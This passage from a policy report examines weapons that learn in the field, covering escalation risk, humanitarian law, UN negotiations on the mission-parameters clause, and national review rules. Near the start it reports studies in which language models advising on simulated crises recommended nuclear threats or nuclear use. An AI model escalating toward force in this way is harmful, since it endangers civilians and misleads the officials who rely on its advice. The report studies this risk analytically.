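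*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment, found less alarming results. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. When a model answered the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched for only 43 percent of questions, and an official who asked only once would not see this variation.

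The cause of the escalation is still unclear. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a war game run at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in which models played out a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The models avoided war in two versions of the game. In a third, they used nuclear weapons after one side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have found the cause. Their result fits the hide-and-seek experiment, in which a simple goal led to behaviour that nobody asked for.

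An AI adviser that recommends force less often isn't always safer. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a wargame about Taiwan, the team playing China attacked two groups of Taiwanese-held islands after an AI running the American side signalled that it wanted to avoid confrontation. The team backed down against human players who seemed readier to fight. Americans played the Chinese side, so this result is only suggestive.

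### Pressure to decide early

Learning systems could raise the risk of war before they attack anything. If a rival's fleet improves every week, leaders may decide that fighting now is safer than fighting next year. If leaders expect jamming to cut their links to their own machines, they may authorize the machines to attack before contact is lost. Both pressures grow when leaders believe rivals will field such systems anyway. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues that shorter decision times and changes in the information leaders receive may matter more than fully autonomous weapons.

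Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied a related problem in a wargame with 580 players. Some players learned that an enemy might be able to hack their nuclear command systems, and others that they could hack the enemy's. Fear of being hacked gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but it encouraged them to delegate or automate decisions. Overconfidence in their ability to hack the enemy was the greater danger, because it encouraged attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

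The players were humans dealing with cyberattacks, so the findings apply to field learning only by analogy. They suggest that people who are unsure of their own systems are more likely to delegate early than to strike early. A government unsure whether its learning fleet still worked might hold back from attacking but give the fleet more freedom in case the link failed. A government convinced that its fleet had learned to beat the enemy's defences could be more dangerous.

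### Why machines might calm a crisis

Losing a machine is easier to accept than losing a crew. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire.

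The same reasoning can lead to more attacks, as seems to have happened in RAND's game, where China targeted uncrewed craft first. Retaliation could then become more common overall, even if each attack were less likely to provoke it. The Iranian case also depended on a person deciding not to strike back, so it is much stronger evidence for using uncrewed machines than for letting them choose the response.

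Faster warning could also help. If a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive and analysts need 5 to confirm the launch, leaders have 10 minutes to decide. Software that confirms it in 1 minute would give them 14. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) says that automated processing already speeds up missile detection in Northeast Asia, but that each added layer gives an attacker more to target.

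Extra time is valuable only if the warning is right. A system that checks its sensors every ten seconds and gives a false alarm once in a million checks will produce about three false alarms a year. Experienced officers can dismiss these if they know what usually causes them, but those causes could change if the system keeps learning in the field. A fast warning system is therefore more likely to be stabilising if it stops learning before it is fielded.

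### From a local failure to a catastrophe

One fleet's mistake could end in nuclear war only if a series of things went wrong. The table lists the best evidence for each step and what evidence is missing.

| Step | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A fleet learns something wrong, and nobody corrects it | Simulations and tests on images | Any public record of weapons that learn as a fleet |
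| It attacks something the other side values highly | Weapons with no sign of field learning have probably chosen targets and killed people | An attack that field learning caused |
| The other side takes the attack for a deliberate act | RAND's wargame and Payne's simulated accidents | A real crisis that began this way |
| Each side answers more strongly than the last | Wargames, and a simple model showing that it is possible | Any measurement of how opposing learning systems respond |
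| The fighting affects nuclear forces or their warning systems | Some communications serve both nuclear and conventional forces | A test of whether a learning fleet would attack them |
| Leaders or machines launch nuclear weapons | Language models have done so in simulations | Evidence that field learning would make a real launch more likely |

Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the whole chain. If each of the six steps had a 10 percent chance of following from the one before, all six would occur once in a million times. At 30 percent, they would occur about once in 1,400 times. Both percentages are invented, but they show how strongly the estimate depends on values nobody has measured. A single problem could also make several steps more likely. Jamming, for example, could hide a fleet's mistake from its operators and prevent the two governments from talking about it.

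The link to nuclear forces needs the most care because it could take several forms. A fleet of learning systems might destroy a radar or communications centre that the other side needs for its nuclear forces, and its leaders could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. Corrupted data could reach a warning system. An AI could also influence a launch without controlling the weapons because, as another RAND paper points out, it could advise people on escalation.

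Direct machine control of nuclear weapons seems the least likely way for learning systems to start or widen a war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some way that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Such a promise covers the final decision but not the quality of the information behind it. Some nuclear weapons may also need autonomy after launch. Status-6, a Russian underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, would have to avoid defences on its own because communicating under water is difficult. That doesn't require it to learn in use, and there is no public evidence that it does.

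Breaking any one link would stop the chain, and a country can work on some links alone. It can keep learning weapons away from sites that serve nuclear forces, or stop the weapons from updating their target models during a crisis. Similarly, Breaking Defense reports that experts in a wargame run by two American research organisations, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed ships even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. They reasoned that fewer accidents would leave fewer incidents for either side to misread.

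## What do law and policy require of a weapon that learns?

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that learn in the field. The rules that apply to them come from international humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces may fight, and from governments' own policies. Most of these rules assume that a weapon stays the same after approval.

### What an attacker has to know

Humanitarian law places duties on people and states, not on machines. A drone can't break the law, but the commander who launches it can.

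The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. When the roadside camera shifted the boundary between its groups, it put delivery vans in the group an analyst had named "military". A commander who ordered an attack on that group would have been attacking civilians without knowing it.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Learning can make this judgement out of date even if the weapon keeps choosing lawful targets. Suppose a commander approves drone attacks on army lorries along an empty road, expecting one civilian death in ten attacks. The drones then learn that the lorries are easier to hit when they slow down at a junction beside a market. The targets are still military, but if each attack there kills three bystanders, ten attacks kill 30 civilians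 instead of the one the commander expected.

Attackers must also take precautions. They have to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, take constant care to spare civilians, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. This duty can favour weapons that learn. If a fleet learns in the morning that a certain vehicle is an ambulance, sending the fleet back in the afternoon with the old model could breach this duty.

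The legal standard for judging a commander's decision is what the commander could reasonably have known at the time, as Singapore's delegate said at talks in Geneva (transcript of 1 September, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). A commander who relied on good test results has not necessarily broken the law if the weapon then does something unexpected. But if the commander knows that the weapon has been changing its target model since the tests, they also know that the results may be out of date.

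Norway's delegate argued at the same meeting that a judgement made before launch is not always enough, because the duty of constant care requires attackers to reassess when circumstances change. A new version of the target model is surely such a change. Humanitarian law therefore allows the model to change, but requires attackers to know enough about the version they are using.

### When does a changed weapon need a new review?

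Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers usually carry out this review, states seldom publish the results, and no outside body checks them.

Britain, France, Russia and China are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Türkiye are not. The United States still reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Ukraine's delegate pointed out that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none.

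Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon, but states disagree about when a modified weapon becomes new. A 2006 guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law, counts a weapon as new if it is modified after passing a review. Under a strict reading, a fleet that updated as often as Thornton and Jakubisin's simulated radios would need a legal review every ten seconds. But if only a new warhead or engine counted, a drone approved to attack tanks would not need another review after it learned to attack buses.

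Negotiators in Geneva looked for a threshold between these extremes. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), would have had states review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. By September 2026, "substantial" had replaced "significant", and states including Mexico and Belgium had concerns about the new word. Britain preferred "material" because lawyers who review weapons already use that standard.

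Some states thought the duty to review new weapons already covered modified ones, so a separate rule was unnecessary. Ukraine disagreed and called the rule an important safeguard against misuse. Peru also wanted to keep it, because later changes to a weapon's targeting may require a legal review.

Tying the review to targeting is sensible, because a lawyer would need to examine a drone's new category of target but would not normally need to examine how a boat learns to steer with a damaged rudder. But somebody has to notice that an update affects targeting before anyone can review it. The camera's own score improved when it began to classify vans as military, so the software would have recorded a successful update and nothing would have prompted a legal review.

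A better approach would be to review the weapon's ability to learn before anyone fields it. As Singapore noted, according to the Red Cross's commentaries, a weapon's effects should be judged by its normal, intended or expected use. If engineers built a drone to relearn its targets, relearning is part of its normal use, and lawyers who examined only the factory version would miss much of what the drone does.

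The lawyers could then approve a range of changes. For example, they might let the drone learn what ten listed types of military vehicle look like in snow or under camouflage, but not add an eleventh type. Changes within the range would need no further review, and the drone would have to stop attacking if a change fell outside it. The lawyers would still depend on engineers to show that the limits work, which is difficult for the same reasons as testing a changing model.

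The December draft said only that states "should" carry out these reviews, in addition to their existing legal obligations. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called for the section on reviews and testing to become part of a binding agreement. But on 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations and that the text created no new ones.

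### The clause on machine learning

The experts worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 the group drafted elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding.

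The December 2025 draft mentioned machine learning once. States were to ensure that a weapon could not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the word "significantly" drew objections at a consultation on 28 January. The word seems to permit any number of small changes. If the camera moved its line by 0.1 metres at each update, no single step would look significant. After eight updates, the line would have moved from 7 metres to 6.2, below the length of the shortest van, and the camera would count every van as military. At one update every ten seconds, that would take 80 seconds. Negotiators could prevent this by requiring that each version be compared with the last one a person approved, not the one just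 before it.

The wording changed several times in the final week of talks:

| Date | The clause on mission parameters |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | The weapon cannot "significantly" modify them without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning |
| 1 September 2026 | Nobody may "substantially" modify them unless a human carries out or authorises the change |
| 3 September 2026 | "Material" replaces "substantially" |
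| 4 September 2026 | Türkiye gives its interpretation of the clause, hours before the group adopts its report |

No delegate who discussed the clause on the afternoon of 1 September mentioned the words about machine learning, so the drafters had probably dropped them by then. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, explained the change to "material" by saying that words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. But "material" is also ambiguous when a model changes in small steps.

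The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, in the early hours of 5 September (UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 2026). The clause on mission parameters very probably survived, since Türkiye was still interpreting it on the last evening and Human Rights Watch does not list it among the provisions dropped from the final text. The clause most likely has the later wording, which covers material changes that no human has carried out or authorised and leaves out machine learning. The evidence for that exact wording is weaker than the evidence that the clause survived.

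The later wording drops the reference to machine learning and covers changes to "mission parameters" made by any means, but it isn't clear that a target model is a mission parameter. A neighbouring clause in the December draft listed limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks. The camera's target type was "military vehicles" both before and after the vans arrived. Only the set of vehicles that met the description had changed, so a government could argue that the mission parameters had stayed the same. Keeping the reference to machine learning would have made this argument much harder.

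### Who can authorise a change, and when?

The wording of 1 September also did not specify which human could authorise a change. Belgium worried that an employee of the manufacturer who had no part in the operation might approve a change proposed by the weapon. Belgium suggested that the person authorising a change should be someone operating the system.

Israel objected to requiring any direct human involvement in updates, because lawful updates can take place within limits people set beforehand. It proposed ruling out only modifications that would violate humanitarian law, which would add almost nothing because the law already forbids violations. But Israel was right that someone can make a real decision about a change in advance, for instance by allowing a drone to adjust its camera settings at dusk.

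China was concerned that the clause could lead to constant human control and prevent changes after activation, even though it allowed changes that a human authorised. The United States said it raised practical and legal problems. The United Arab Emirates supported it because it would keep people in control of substantial changes without imposing conditions on human intervention.

Under Türkiye's interpretation, a weapon could still perform functions such as navigation and self-protection within parameters that a person had already authorised. That seems reasonable for navigation. For targeting, much depends on how specific the authorisation is. A commander can assess the change described by "Learn to recognise these three tanks in snow". But a commander who signed "Learn whatever improves your results" at the start of a war would be authorising thousands of changes that could not be assessed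 because nobody had yet imagined them.

Denmark welcomed the removal of the words "while active in an operational context" from the clause. On a plain reading, the rule without those words also covers changes made between missions, so a fleet that shared updates overnight in its hangar would need a human to authorise material changes, just as it would in the air.

### How predictability and reliability disappeared

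Participants in the January consultation had also complained that the draft omitted predictability and reliability. A later version added both, along with explainability and traceability, and by 2 September delegates were arguing about how strict the requirements should be.

The United Arab Emirates and other states asked how predictable and reliable a weapon would have to be. France, Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", which would have let the standard depend on the situation. Ukraine regarded both requirements as common sense, since any responsible user would want a predictable and reliable weapon. Britain preferred to treat traceability as part of explainability, because engineers call a system "traceable" when people can reconstruct the data and logic behind its output, not when they can trace a weapon back to a responsible person.

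The final report contains none of the four terms. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening provisions that had wide support, and reports that references to design and development disappeared. Those references matter for weapons that learn because engineers decide, long before a commander uses the weapon, whether it can change its own target model.

In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcript of 8 September, in den Bosch described a requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

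This requirement is useful but weaker, because a commander can know that a drone chooses the wrong target one time in five without that making the drone reliable. Traceability also matters more for a weapon that learns than for one with a frozen model, because later updates may have replaced the version that made a mistake.

### Is a weapon that learns always unpredictable?

Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable, and limiting how armed forces use the rest. It considers a weapon unpredictable if it is designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. It has named machine learning as a cause of unpredictability, especially when the weapon continues to learn in use. The December draft contained a related prohibition on using weapons whose effects people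 cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires.

Both versions depend on a weapon's effects and not on whether its model changes. The Red Cross told the September talks that the law doesn't necessarily demand direct control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack. Some kinds of field learning could meet that test:

| The weapon | Can its user anticipate the effects? |
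|---|---|
| Learns to steer in strong wind, with a frozen target model | Usually, and perhaps better than before |
| Attacks only what both a learning model and a frozen one classify as a target | Largely, because learning can't add targets that the frozen model would reject |
| Learns new views of approved vehicle types, and a person tests each update before use | Yes, if the tests are good enough |
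| Regroups vehicles without labels and attacks those in the "military" group | No, because the group may come to include civilian vehicles |
| Uses a frozen model in conditions that nobody tested | Perhaps not, although it learns nothing |

Freezing a weapon's model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make the weapon predictable in the Red Cross's sense. The second weapon in the table still needs some care, because if it may attack only twice and learns to leave one vehicle alone, that leaves an attack it can use on another vehicle later. The frozen model would also have accepted that other vehicle as a target, but the commander may not have expected the weapon to reach it.

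There is a good case for a stricter rule that bans any learning during a mission that affects targeting. Whether a weapon is "sufficiently" predictable is a matter of judgement, and officers under pressure may judge generously. An engineer can check before launch that the software cannot change the target model, which is much easier than predicting everything it might learn. However, the rule would also prohibit cautious designs like the second one, which could learn to spare ambulances. A treaty could exempt learning that only removes targets, but inspectors would then have to verify that it did not add any.

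The Red Cross also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house is normally civilian and becomes a military objective only through its use or purpose, for instance while soldiers fire from it. Its status can change within minutes, so a weapon is more likely to attack it after it has become civilian again. The restriction would make field learning less appealing. If an enemy switched from armoured vehicles to ordinary pick-up trucks, a fleet could learn to find the trucks but could not lawfully attack them on its own. It could still use what it learned about a new type of tank.

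### Why there is no treaty

The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with the experts' report. A UN General Assembly resolution had asked them to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Jurist reports that the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

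The United States favoured voluntary rules, and its lawyers insisted during the talks that the text should not present new ideas as existing law. In March the United States rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Pakistan replied that safeguards should be judged by whether they can meet today's challenges, not by whether the words already appear in humanitarian law.

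Pakistan returned to the subject in September and distinguished care (how a person behaves) from capacity (what a person can do). A commander might act with great care but have no means of limiting what a fleet learns after launch, and would still satisfy a rule that required only care.

The American position was less permissive than its March wording might suggest. By September, the United States accepted that attackers always need a responsible chain of command, an assessment of a weapon's expected effects and measures to limit civilian harm. It also proposed measures to monitor a weapon and cancel attacks "to the extent feasible". This qualification is realistic because jamming could make monitoring and cancellation impossible.

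Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and sees no convincing reason for further restrictions. It accepts that people must control such weapons but wants each state to choose how. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm to civilians in war. More accurate weapons might do so, but nobody has shown this for weapons that learn in the field.

China calls human control a core element and supports developing rules within the convention, but it is wary of detailed limits. In September it opposed listing the scale, duration and area of an operation among the measures that states should take, arguing that different battles call for different ways of meeting the same legal principles. In a statement welcoming the experts' consensus report, China asked for a mandate that all members could accept but did not demand immediate treaty negotiations.

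Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding agreement. Austria's delegate warned in September that without legal clarity, each country would interpret the law in its own way. By then 76 states had called for negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership. In November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Because that category is broader, comparing the two figures doesn't measure growth in support.

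Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Existing law requires commanders to anticipate the effects of their weapons, but it doesn't specify how far a model may change through field learning before a commander's knowledge of it is out of date. The proposed rules address this only with words such as "significant" and "material". A treaty would have to define those words, or name a body to do so, before it added much to what the law already requires.

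### What governments require of themselves

National policies could fill some of these gaps sooner. The most detailed, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive this approval, but not the legal review, for urgent military need.

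Two parts of the directive are relevant to weapons that learn. After a system has passed its operational tests, any change requires more testing to make sure that its safety features still work. A modified version of an approved weapon also needs a new review by senior officials if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the original.

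These rules don't ban learning in the field, but they are poorly suited to it. They rely partly on regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that a change hasn't broken anything, and the camera's bad update would have passed them. The directive also calls for extra testing of new "operating states". Engineers often use that term for modes such as searching, tracking and attacking, and a drone can learn to attack the wrong vehicles without gaining a new mode. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of something that can change an operating state, which is the safer interpretation. The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 could settle whether learning counts as such a change, but no new version is public.

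Britain, France and NATO have taken different approaches. Britain's main policy is *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which its defence ministry published in 2022. The French defence ministry's ethics committee set out its view in 2021. NATO adopted principles for responsible AI that year and revised its AI strategy in 2024.

| Policy | What it requires when a system changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
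| United States | New tests after changes, and a new senior review if the weapon differs substantially | How to apply this to a model that changes during a mission |
| Britain | Regular review and testing of performance limits, particularly as systems learn | How large a change may be before somebody must stop the system |
| France | No weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework | How wide the framework may be |
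| NATO | Testing throughout a system's life, and a way to disengage it if it behaves unexpectedly | Whether a particular weapon may learn, which members decide for themselves |

The French committee came closest to using learning to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. It distinguished fully autonomous weapons, which France rejects, from weapons with some autonomous functions, which France may use under human command. A weapon counts as fully autonomous partly because it can rewrite its own rules, especially those on attacking targets, without a human command assessing the situation. This test is clearer than the British requirement for regular review. But it could still allow a drone that learned new camouflage patterns within limits set by its commander. The camera's defenders could also argue again that the camera had followed the same rule throughout.

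China's 2018 paper also made learning part of its definition. One of its five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon is "evolution" beyond what people expect. A drone that only became better at recognising known tanks would not show evolution in this sense. In 2022, China used a similar list to describe weapons it considered unacceptable.

The definition also leaves out any learning weapon with an off switch, so it restricts much less than it appears to. In September 2026, China criticized the clause on mission parameters, the part of the UN text that bears most directly on field learning. That is another reason not to treat the 2018 paper as a promise to avoid weapons that learn.
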